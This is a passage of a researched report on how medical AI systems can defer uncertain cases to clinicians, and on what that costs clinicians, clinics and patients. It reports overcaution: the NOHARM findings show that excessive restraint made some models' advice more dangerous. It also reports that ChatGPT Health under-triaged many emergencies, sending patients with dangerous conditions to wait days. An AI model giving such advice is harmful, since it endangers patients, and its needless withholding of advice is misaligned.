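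To weigh errors against manual review, the researchers asked clinicians and chart reviewers how many charts they would read by hand to avoid one error. The six replies they used averaged 13.5 charts for a false positive and 8 for a false negative. Under Chow's rule, the model should then record "yes" only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/13.5, or 7.4%, and "no" only if it is below 1/8, or 12.5%. The researchers instead searched for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total penalty for errors and manual review, a method that works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

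| Fact extracted | Abstained | Sensitivity, one threshold | Sensitivity, two thresholds | Share of "yes" records that were right, one threshold | The same, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 43% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Rectal cancer surgery | 9% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Low anterior resection | 10% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Abdominoperineal resection | 5% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

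The last two rows are types of rectal surgery. The models therefore spared people between 57% and 95% of the chart reading, not counting the charts they read to label data. In the glioblastoma group, people read the charts of 629 of the 1,195 patients to build and test the model. If the model then handled 57% of the rest, it saved only about a quarter of all the chart reading. The method would be more worthwhile with a larger archive.

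Some of the model's apparent errors were the human readers' mistakes, and the researchers corrected those labels. A clinic should do the same, and also recheck some cases where the model and the reader agreed. If it checks only the disagreements, it will find only the reader mistakes that counted against the model.

A 2024 competition built the cost of errors into its score. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, describe how eight teams built systems to turn hospital staff's questions into database queries. About a fifth of the 1,167 test questions had no answer in the database. A system scored:

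- 1 for a correct query, or for abstaining from an unanswerable question
- 0 for abstaining from an answerable question
- $-c$ for a wrong query, or for any query in response to an unanswerable question

The final score is the average, as a percentage. The main ranking used $c = 10$. If a question is certainly answerable, answering it has a positive expected score when $(1-p) - 10p > 0$, where $p$ is the chance of error. This requires $p$ to be below 1/11, or about 9%.

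The number of errors follows from the difference between the scores at $c = 0$ and $c = 10$:

| System | Score at $c = 0$ | Score at $c = 10$ | Wrong queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research and KAIST (fine-tuned ChatGPT) | 88.17 | 81.32 | 8 |
| AIRI NLP (T5-3B) | 68.89 | 44.04 | 29 |
| Saama Technologies (CodeLlama-7b and ChatGPT) | 53.21 | 36.08 | 20 |
| Project PRIMUS (SQLCoder-7b-2) | 14.14 | −713.37 | 849 |
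| Abstaining from everything | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The winner answered a little over 800 questions, so its selective risk was about 1%. Saama's system made fewer errors than AIRI's but scored lower because it withheld too many good queries. With a penalty above about 20, Saama's would score higher. Which system is best depends partly on the penalty, so a hospital should set its own penalty before comparing products.

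Lee and colleagues also report a version in which $c$ equals the number of test questions, so one mistake outweighs all the correct answers. Every team scored below zero. This penalty is hard to interpret because it would double if the test had twice as many questions, even if the system's error rate stayed the same.

The questions started as templates from a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean hospital, which ChatGPT then reworded. The database held the records of 100 real patients. The organisers chose the share of unanswerable questions. The third-place team set its confidence threshold from that share in the practice data, which was safe only because the test had the same share. If a hospital's staff asked more unanswerable questions, the same threshold could let through many more wrong queries.

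### Building the error limit into the selection

StratCP, from the Zitnik Lab's 2026 preprint *Act or Defer*, selects the cases to act on so that their expected error rate stays within a chosen limit. It gives the clinician a set of possible answers for each remaining case.

Ordinary conformal sets don't control the errors among the selected cases. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), which supplies the theory behind StratCP's selection, includes an example in which 90% of the sets contained the right answer, as guaranteed, but about 80% of the candidates identified as promising from those sets were false positives.

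StratCP starts with confidence scores for the new cases and for past cases that experts have labelled. In the simplest version of the method, each new draft $j$ then gets a conformal p-value,

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of wrong past drafts scoring at least as high as draft } j}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of past drafts, right and wrong. A small value means that wrong drafts rarely looked this convincing.

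Next, the method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of errors among the selected cases. Suppose there are 999 past drafts and 100 new ones, and the budget is 5%. The method sorts the new drafts by p-value:

| Rank of new draft | Wrong past drafts scoring as high | p-value | Estimated errors among new drafts scoring as high | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
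| 20 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 13 | 0.014 | 1.4 | 3.5% |
| 60 | 27 | 0.028 | 2.8 | 4.7% |
| 80 | 59 | 0.060 | 6.0 | 7.5% |

At rank 60, the p-value is 0.028, which means an estimated 2.8 errors with this score or higher among the 100 new drafts. That is 4.7% of the 60 drafts ranked this high. The method selects all drafts down to the last rank at which this estimated error rate is at most 5%. If that is rank 60, the system sends 60 drafts and defers the other 40.

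The deferred drafts are harder than average, so a cut-off based on all past cases would make their prediction sets too small. StratCP applies the same selection rule to the past cases, keeps those it would also have deferred, and calibrates the sets on them alone. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops the general idea of sets that remain valid for a selected group, including one chosen under a budget. For a dosing question, the clinician might receive "700 or 1,400 mg", with a guarantee that such sets contain the right dose 95% of the time among deferred cases. Building these sets requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it would not work directly on free-text replies, whereas the selection step needs only a score and a right-or-wrong label.

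Zitnik Lab tested StratCP on two image models, RETFound for retinal photographs and UNI for tumour slides. With a 5% limit on wrong selections and 39 possible eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients, 4.8% of them wrongly. Standard conformal prediction selected 97.5, with 4.0% wrong. In identifying tumours with an IDH mutation, the standard method exceeded the limit, with 9.6% wrong compared with 4.6% for StratCP. A companion paper, also called *Act or Defer*, applies the method to models trained on health records, on tasks such as predicting length of stay and new diagnoses of pancreatic cancer. *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, lists prospective trials as future work.

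The guarantee is an average over many batches, so any single batch can exceed 5%. It doesn't cover particular groups of patients unless the clinic calibrates for them separately. If the system handles messages one at a time, the 5% limit applies to the chance that a message is both answered and wrong. At 60% coverage, that would allow a selective risk of 8.3%. A clinic that wants a tighter limit on selective risk could process each night's messages together.

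The guarantee still holds with a small calibration set, but it can be useless, as Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) demonstrate on medical images. With only 99 past drafts, no p-value can be lower than 0.01, so the method would have to select at least 20 of the 100 new drafts or none.

The guarantee breaks when the new cases differ from the past ones. Conformal methods assume exchangeability, which roughly means that no one could tell the old and new cases apart if they were shuffled together. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026), a preprint, tested a related guarantee on software that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs. That guarantee failed across three public databases with different cameras and populations. StratCP therefore needs labelled cases from the place where the clinic will use it, and new ones when that place changes.

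### Learning when to use another decision-maker

Learning to defer uses local data on the recipient's accuracy as well as the model's. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) introduced CoDoC, an early medical example that works with existing image classifiers without changing them.

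For each past case, CoDoC needs the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how accurate the classifier and the clinician are at each score, and defers to the clinician wherever the clinician does better. The designer chooses how much weight to give to missed disease and to false alarms. If the classifier is right 70% of the time at middling scores and the clinician 85%, cases with those scores go to the clinician. At extreme scores the classifier may do better, in which case CoDoC uses its result.

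With few past cases, many cut-offs look equally good. CoDoC smooths its estimates so that a few odd cases don't decide the result. Smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 tuning cases and made almost no difference with large sets.

The researchers used UK mammograms from 25,856 women to simulate deferral to the usual process, in which two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC correctly cleared 96.9% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.1% for the usual process, and detected about the same share of cancers. It reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. But the readers' opinions came from old records, so the study doesn't show what readers would do if they received only the hard cases.

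Deferral doesn't always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial classifiers. For the two strongest, the researchers trained the deferral rule on the test cases, which should have made it look better than it was, but it still hardly improved on the classifiers alone. A clinic can run the same check before it builds a deferral system around a model's confidence score.

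*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) applies a similar idea to text, but defers to another model instead of a clinician. A small classifier based on BERT, an older type of language model, labels the text first. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the label is wrong, using 18 features such as the classifier's uncertainty and the presence of words like "discontinued". If that probability is high enough, the system passes the text to GPT-5-nano.

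One task was to find drug side effects in sentences from published case reports, and the other was to classify treatment outcomes in real hospital discharge summaries. The system declined to answer in 7% of side-effect cases and 16.8% of outcome cases.

| System | F1, side effects | F1, treatment outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 | 0.967 |
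| Fixed confidence threshold | 0.921 | 0.971 |
| Learned rule | 0.928 | 0.980 |

GPT-5-nano was much worse than the small classifier at finding side effects, but passing it a few cases helped because it found some that the classifier missed.

The evidence that the learned rule is better than a simple threshold is weak. Its advantage is less than 0.01 on both tasks, and Kondadadi and Ortega acknowledge that differences this small may not be statistically significant. On the 500 side-effect sentences, it amounts to two more correct answers. The paper's error analysis lists 36 remaining errors on that task, but the reported accuracy implies 21. The logistic regression is trained to predict only when the small classifier fails, so GPT-5-nano's own errors affect the result only through the final choice of threshold.

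GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 labeled the treatment outcomes, and the researchers kept only the 83.8% of cases on which the two models agreed. This probably removed many of the hardest cases, which a hospital would still have to handle. An expert checked 139 of the labels and found no mistakes, but the label error rate could still be as high as about 2%, which is more than the 1.4% of cases in which the learned rule disagreed with the labels.

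### Groups with different error rates

A threshold can be safe on average but unsafe for some patients. Suppose 60 of the 600 answered messages are from patients with kidney disease, and 6 of the 12 errors are in those 60. The error rate is 10% for these patients and 1.1% for everyone else. The interval for the kidney disease group runs from about 4% to 21%, so the clinic can't determine the group's exact error rate, but it can conclude that the rate is above the 2% limit.

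*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, reports that in data from several hospitals, prediction sets contained the right answer for 90% of patients overall but only 82% of those with few missing values. Calibrating each group separately can close such a gap, but it leaves fewer cases per group, so it is worthwhile only when the groups differ enough to justify the extra noise.

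CoDoC applied one deferral rule to all patients. Its classifier raised too many false alarms in women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of their scans even though it had no access to their ages. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the human reader alone still did better for these women.

A clinic should choose the patient groups before it sees the results, because among dozens of groups, one or two will look bad by chance. It should start with groups for which there is a plausible reason to expect the model to fail. For dosing, these include patients with kidney disease, pregnant women, and people who write in a second language. The clinic will often have to collect extra cases from small groups, since supporting a 2% limit takes about 150 answered cases even if the model makes no errors. Until it has enough cases, it can defer those patients' messages to a clinician. It should also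 compare coverage between groups, because patients in a group that the model seldom answers may wait longer for replies.

### Auditing answers and detecting drift

Once the system is in use, clinicians see the cases it defers but not the ones it answers. Complaints won't reveal every wrong answer, because a patient who receives a plausible but wrong dose may never find out. The clinic therefore needs to audit a random sample of answered cases and have reviewers mark them as they did in the original test.

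Suppose the model answers 600 messages a week and clinicians audit 50 of them. At a 2% error rate, they should find about four errors in four weeks. If they investigate whenever they find nine or more in that time, about 2% of four-week periods will produce a false alarm. If the error rate rises to 6%, they have about an 85% chance of noticing within four weeks. Over those four weeks, the model will send nearly 100 more wrong answers than it would have at the old rate. A larger audit would detect the change sooner.

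Deferred cases can show whether the threshold is too strict. The system can store its unsent draft, hide it from the clinician, and compare it with the clinician's decision. If the two nearly always agree, the model is probably deferring too often.

A change in the mix of patients can raise the error rate even if the model stays the same. In the example above, if messages from patients with kidney disease went from 10% to 20% of the answered messages, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to 2.9%.

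Changing the model or prompt can change what the scores mean. A new version may be more accurate overall but score 80% of messages above 0.94, up from 60%, including many that it gets wrong. Kondadadi and Ortega warn that deferral rules learned today may need recalibration as language models improve. The clinic should keep the model version and prompt wording constant, and repeat the test on fresh labelled cases before changing either. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the clinic's test results may no longer apply.

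Coverage can be tracked without labels, so a sudden rise or fall is a useful early warning that something has changed. But steady coverage doesn't prove that the model is safe. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* tested four medical models that take images and text, and found that they gave confident wrong answers when the image was corrupted, the text was noisy or the two didn't match. A confidence threshold would let such answers through.

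The clinic needs to log the model version, prompt, confidence score, threshold and action for each case so that it can trace problems. MedLog, an open protocol that Zitnik Lab announced in June 2026, records individual uses of medical AI for this kind of audit. It has had four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. When an audit finds too many errors, the clinic can raise the threshold or defer every message until it has retested the system, provided it has enough clinicians to answer them.

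## What deferral costs clinicians, clinics and patients

The worked examples so far assign each deferral a fixed penalty of 5, on a scale where a wrong answer has a penalty of 100. The 5 has to cover the clinician's time, the patient's wait and anything that goes wrong in the meantime. A clinic can measure most of this, but some of it doesn't appear in the clinic's own queue.

### What to measure

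| Cost | Who bears it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Clinician | Minutes from opening a deferred case to closing it, including time spent reading the record |
| Interruption | Clinician | How often a deferred case breaks into another task, and how long the clinician takes to resume that task |
| Queueing delay | Patient | Time from message to reply, by urgency, including the slowest 5% |
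| Repeated work | Clinic | Share of cases that staff open more than once before resolving them |
| Needless visits | Patient and clinic | Share of resulting visits that an independent reviewer thinks a message could have replaced |
| Advice that never came | Patient | Harm found by following up a sample of patients who waited, gave up or got no answer |

Software can log review and waiting times. To find needless visits and harm, someone has to contact patients or read their later records.

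Review time is easiest to judge per error prevented. On the invented risk–coverage curve for 1,000 messages, a cut-off of 0.85 defers 200 messages, 70 of which the model would have got wrong. If a clinician spends four minutes on each message and makes no mistakes, review takes about 11 minutes per error prevented. Raising the cut-off to 0.94 defers another 200 messages but prevents only 28 more errors, at about 29 minutes per error.

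The four-minute figure is an assumption, since none of the studies below timed clinicians answering deferred portal messages. A clinic should time its own staff on deferred messages, because an average over all messages would probably be too low.

Answering deferred messages in batches reduces interruptions but usually makes waits longer. A clinician who answers 60 messages as they arrive may be interrupted 60 times in a six-hour day. Checking the queue once an hour cuts that to six interruptions but adds about half an hour to the average wait. Deadlines limit how long messages can wait for a batch. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a 15-minute deadline for doctors to rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health.

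### How quickly a queue builds up

Suppose, as an illustration, that a clinic receives 400 messages in a six-hour day. One clinician answers the deferred ones, spends four minutes on each on average, and does nothing else. The simplest queue model assumes that messages arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that the clinician takes messages in order. The average time from deferral to completion is then

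$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho},$$

where $s$ is the average review time and $\rho$ is the share of the clinician's day that the deferred messages take up. Deferring 15% produces 60 messages, or 240 minutes of work in a 360-minute day, so $\rho$ is 2/3 and $W$ is 12 minutes.

| Share deferred | Messages a day | Average time at 4 minutes each | Average time at 6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
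| 10% | 40 | 7 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 15% | 60 | 12 minutes | grows without limit |
| 20% | 80 | 36 minutes | grows without limit |
| 25% | 100 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Raising the deferral rate from 15% to 20% adds a third to the clinician's work but triples the wait. At 25%, the clinician receives 100 messages a day and has time for only 90, so the backlog grows by about ten a day.

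The last column assumes six minutes per message because the model defers messages that are hard for it, and these may be hard for the clinician too. At that rate, 60 messages fill the whole day. The queue keeps growing because the clinician has no spare time to make up for quiet periods when no messages are waiting.

In this model, one more deferred message adds about $s/(1-\rho)^2$ minutes of waiting across all patients. If each review takes four minutes and the clinic defers 15% of messages, that is 36 minutes, of which the patient who sent the message waits 12 and other patients wait 24. If the clinic defers 20%, the total is 324 minutes, of which other patients wait 288. A fixed penalty per deferral that is about right at 15% will therefore be much too low at 20%.

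These are long-run averages. If the clinician starts every morning with an empty queue, the average wait at 20% is closer to 20 minutes than 36. But in practice, messages tend to come in bursts and clinicians have other work, and both lengthen the wait.

An error limit can commit a clinic to more staff than it expects. On the invented curve, the clinic needed a cut-off of 0.94 to keep selective risk under 2%, which meant deferring 40% of messages. If it receives 400 messages a day, it defers 160. At four minutes each, those take 640 minutes, or nearly two clinicians' full days.

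Extra staff help a great deal when the queue is near its limit. If 20% of messages are deferred and each takes four minutes to handle, adding a second clinician would cut the average turnaround time from 36 minutes to 5. Each clinician would spend only 44% of the time on messages, but could do other work in the remaining time only if they accepted interruptions.

A cheaper option is to move urgent messages to the front of the queue. If one deferred message in ten gets priority, the clinician finishes those about 8 minutes after they arrive, on average, and the others after 39 minutes instead of 36. This works only if the system can tell which messages are urgent.

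### Sending patients to the wrong place

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested how well it judges urgency. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, and the researchers ran each one under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) or impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

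That advice would look cautious in a simple count of referrals because it sends the patient to a doctor. An evaluation of deferral therefore has to check both whether the model referred the case and how soon the clinician will see it.

The tool also did badly on minor problems. The abstract gives figures of 35% for nonurgent cases and 48% for emergencies. These are probably the shares it triaged correctly, since it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. If so, it got about 65% of nonurgent cases wrong, and because these were the least urgent cases, it must have recommended too much care in each of them. The tool would then cause both needless visits and dangerous delays, and making it more cautious across the board would reduce the delays but add to the visits.

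Irrelevant details also changed its advice. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were 11.7 times as high when friends or family played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The 95% interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, an NPR report from March 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to treat 52% as the real-world rate, because clinicians wrote the vignettes and deliberately included difficult cases. But real conversations could also go worse. In an Oxford study described in the same report, people consulted chatbots about scenarios the researchers had given them, and only 43% then made the right decision about what to do next. One user mentioned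 the worst headache of their life, and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. Another described the same scenario without that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying home. OpenAI said that this study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the problems.

Results also depend on which cases are tested. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models triaged 50 vignettes with an overall accuracy of 89%. They generally recognised the emergencies, but more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be observed at home. Half of the vignettes were emergencies, so sending every patient to the emergency department would have been 50% accurate.

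A clinic's inbox should contain far fewer emergencies, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that 8 of the 400 daily messages are emergencies, and that the system wrongly marks 10% of the rest as urgent. The priority queue then contains about 39 false alarms and at most 8 real emergencies.

Not every false alarm leads to a visit. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review not limited to language models, found over-triage rates from 8% to 29% and under-triage rates from 2% to 17%. In the study with the 8% rate, the tool over-triaged 10 of 126 people, and six of those 10 intended to follow the advice. If all six did so, that would be about 5 needless visits per 100 users. In another study, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies had not visited an emergency department within 48 hours. A clinic therefore can't count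 needless visits from the tool's advice alone and has to check where patients went.

### Harm from advice that never came

Withholding advice can be as dangerous as giving bad advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for written advice. The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated how much harm would follow from taking each inappropriate action or leaving out each appropriate one. These harms are potential, because no patient received the models' advice.

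The researchers also scored a baseline that recommended only reassurance in every case, with no tests or treatment.

| | Severely harmful errors in 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Best model result | 11.8 | 9% |
| Worst model result | 40.1 | 22% |
| Reassurance only | 29 | 29% |

Doing nothing led to severe errors in a larger share of cases than any model did. However, it resulted in fewer errors overall than the worst models, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, which made about 40 each. Those models' errors fell in fewer cases, so the paper's claim that inaction did more potential harm than every model holds only for the count of affected cases.

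Leaving out something important, such as a critical test, accounted for 76.6% of the models' severe errors and 50.2% of all their harmful errors, including mild ones. The abstract gives the larger figure without making clear that it covers only severe errors. The benchmark's design explains part of this, since omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors even for a baseline that picked actions at random. The best models did better mainly because they missed fewer necessary tests and other steps.

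Wu and colleagues also measured "restraint", which is high when a model recommends few actions of uncertain value. Across 176 models and combinations of models, safety was highest at moderate restraint. Prompting for less restraint made GPT-5 safer but Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. Telling a model to be careful can therefore make its advice more dangerous if it is already too reluctant to recommend actions.

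A patient reassured that nothing is wrong may stop looking for help. If she reads instead that the system can't advise her, she may phone the clinic, and with deferral a clinician eventually sees the case. The NOHARM baseline is therefore a poor estimate of the harm from a well-run queue, but it shows why a designer shouldn't assign zero harm to silence. The NOHARM cases were also puzzling enough for a doctor to have consulted a specialist, so inaction may do less harm in a routine inbox.

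The danger of a wait depends on what the patient does during it. If the woman with nerve pain has a creatinine of 2.0, she takes too much gabapentin every day she waits. The clinic could send an acknowledgement telling her not to raise the dose before she hears back, and to call at once if she becomes unusually drowsy or confused. This would take no clinician time once the clinic had approved the wording, but it would leave her present dose unchanged.

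The clinician who receives a deferred case may not do better than the model. In NOHARM, ten internists answered cases from a 30-case subset of the benchmark, using the internet and reference works but no AI tools. The best model's safety score was 9.7 percentage points higher than theirs, while the weakest models scored well below them.

### Watching, reviewing or waiting for a flag

The amount of work also depends on how many cases a clinician has to see. Google has tested two forms of supervision with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses.

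The more intensive form had a physician watch every conversation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which ran from April to November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, which 98 of them attended. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The physician watched by video call and screen sharing, could stop the chat for safety reasons, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any mistakes.

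The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as about 3%, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. According to the preprint, supervisors intervened three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the later version in *The Lancet*, reports one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases. Depending on the count, a physician watched between 16 and 33 conversations for each intervention.

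Live supervision was reasonable for a first trial, but it can't save labour on its own, because a second physician has to attend besides the one who sees the patient. It also made the system harder for patients to use, because screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer. About 7% of enrolled patients couldn't finish because of device problems.

Some doctors in the study also said they had to review the same patient more than once because AMIE's transcripts arrived outside their usual preparation time. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so connecting them could fix much of this.

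In the less intensive form, a physician reviews the model's work later. Vedadi and colleagues built one such system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It takes the patient's history but gives no individual medical advice. It then writes a note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can edit both, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios.

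Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. They approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. If patients in the other 6.7% needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. The times also come from two different studies, and the saving may be smaller compared with the spoken consultations most doctors are used to, which are probably faster than typed ones.

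The physicians found the review demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. Independent raters judged that the physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. Vedadi and colleagues note that the reviewers had no special training for the task and could not contact the patients directly. Still, a clinic that pays physicians to review every draft should check that the review improves the drafts.

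Most of this report assumes that clinicians review only flagged cases. Vedadi and colleagues cite ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India. It sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. Several people therefore work on each deferred question, but the process also improves the chatbot's knowledge base, which could reduce later deferrals.

This form of deferral needs a flag that reliably identifies likely errors. Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's internal reasoning and found that its confidence rose during a conversation whether or not its diagnosis was correct. Neither its confidence nor the spread of its probabilities was associated with accuracy. If the clinic had replaced live supervision with a review of low-confidence cases, the score would have done little to identify the wrong diagnoses.

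### Does deferral save labour?

Suppose a clinic gets 400 messages a day, and clinicians would take an average of four minutes to answer each one, but six minutes for each of the hardest 15%.

| Policy | Clinician minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Clinicians answer every message | 1,600 |
| Clinicians review every draft, in 40% less time | 960 |
| Clinicians answer the deferred 15% and audit ten other replies | 400 |

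The 40% comes from g-AMIE and may not apply to short messages. On these figures, deferring only the hard cases saves 1,200 minutes, or 75% of the work. This is less than the model's 85% coverage because the deferred messages take longer and the audit takes time.

If the clinic had to defer 40% of messages to meet its error limit, and each also took six minutes, the deferred work alone would take 960 minutes. Reviewing every draft would take no more time, and a clinician would see every reply before it went out.

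The time saved also depends on whether staff correct the model's wrong answers. If the model answered 340 messages a day with a 2% error rate, it would send about seven wrong replies. Spending half an hour correcting each one would take staff another 210 minutes and cut the saving to about 1,000 minutes. If nobody noticed the errors, the clinic would appear to save more time, but patients would bear the consequences.

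The evidence of saved labour is better for narrow tasks, such as those in the record extraction and mammogram studies described earlier, than for conversations with patients. The AMIE clinic study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the appointments took less time overall. In a press release quoted by TechTarget, Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, said that AI tools must be shown to be safe and acceptable in real care before anyone evaluates their effect on workload.

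*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) is a commentary on Quicker, a system that drafts recommendations for clinical guidelines. Quicker takes 20 to 40 minutes to do work that commonly takes months, but rechecking everything by hand would cancel that gain. Zhang and Fu suggest checking a sample, with more attention to the steps where the system is weakest. They also warn that deferring too often could delay care. They have not tested their proposals.

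A clinic could settle the question for its own inbox by using the system only in randomly chosen weeks. It would need to record all the clinician time spent on messages in weeks with and without the system, including time spent on audits, corrections, phone calls and any extra appointments in the weeks that follow. Counting only the messages the model answered would miss most of this time.

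## How clinicians decide after the model defers

Deferral helps the patient only if the clinician then makes a good decision. Most estimates of how well a model and a clinician work together come from old records. Researchers take the model's answer where it was confident and the clinician's recorded answer everywhere else, then count the errors. The CoDoC mammogram results came from this method. The method assumes that clinicians who learn that the model has abstained decide exactly as they would without a model.

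### Does the clinician ignore the model's silence?

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of this assumption. The study used software that filters out empty pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and passes uncertain ones to people, who look for animals. The results suggest that the message sent with a deferred picture may affect how people see the task, how much they trust the software and how accurate their final answers are.

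In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 US hospital clinicians, mostly physicians, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners. They wrote 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination. Participants judged how likely each condition was and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the true diagnoses.

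The model, which was not a language model, combined a neural network that analyzed the chest X-ray with a simpler model that used the patient's recorded data. It gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and 75% of its 135 predictions were correct.

Each participant saw nine cases, the first three without the model. For the other six, half the participants saw every prediction. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them. These participants first had to pass a one-question quiz checking that they understood the message did not mean the model had predicted that the condition was absent.

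The table shows treatment decisions for the 28 predictions that the researchers chose to hide, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | Clinician alone | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of lost accuracy. It eliminated almost all the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. With the predictions hidden, clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 conditions that needed treatment than they had on their own. That increase is statistically significant, but the remaining 7-point gap in overall accuracy is not.

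Overall accuracy can hide this change. With the predictions hidden, clinicians diagnosed 62% of the same conditions correctly, almost as many as on their own (63%). But missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and false ones fell from 28% to 21%, although chance could explain these smaller shifts. The first version of the paper reported accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%, so readers may find a more reassuring account of the same experiment.

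Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians, despite the quiz, took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The visible predictions may also have made the other conditions easier to think of. Either could happen with the gabapentin message. If the system reports that it found no drug interactions and defers on the kidney dose, a busy prescriber might remember the reassurance and overlook the unresolved dose.

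The increase in missed treatments is less certain than it looks in the table, because everyone worked through the cases without the model first, and tiredness in the later cases could explain part of the increase. Only the comparison between the last two columns is randomised, and the rate of missed treatment is practically the same in both.

The researchers also used the true diagnoses, which no clinic has, to choose which predictions to hide. This separates the clinicians' reaction from the quality of the deferral rule, but it makes the rule unrealistically good. A real rule would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

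Experience with decision support tools may limit the increase in missed treatments. Among the 181 participants who had never used such a tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% when they decided alone to 43% with predictions hidden. Among the 78 who had, they rose from 35% to 37%. This comparison was exploratory, with no significance tests, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so it doesn't prove that training would solve the problem. Among physicians as a whole, missed treatments still rose by 11 points.

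The decision rule should therefore use the error rate $q$ of clinicians who know that the model has deferred. In this experiment, $q$ was 38% for clinicians working alone and 45% for those who saw the deferral message. With a penalty of 100 for an error and 5 for a deferral, the chance of error above which the model should defer would rise from 43% to 50%. A designer who used old records of clinicians working alone would defer some cases that the model should have answered.

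This experiment is most relevant to systems that answer part of a case. When a system defers a whole message and shows nothing else, the prescriber has no other predictions to rely on. That is closer to the study by Bondi and colleagues, in which people saw either all of the software's output or none of it. Jabbour and colleagues report that deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions in that study too. Deferring a whole message that contains several linked questions may be safer than answering the easy parts.

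### What simulations leave out

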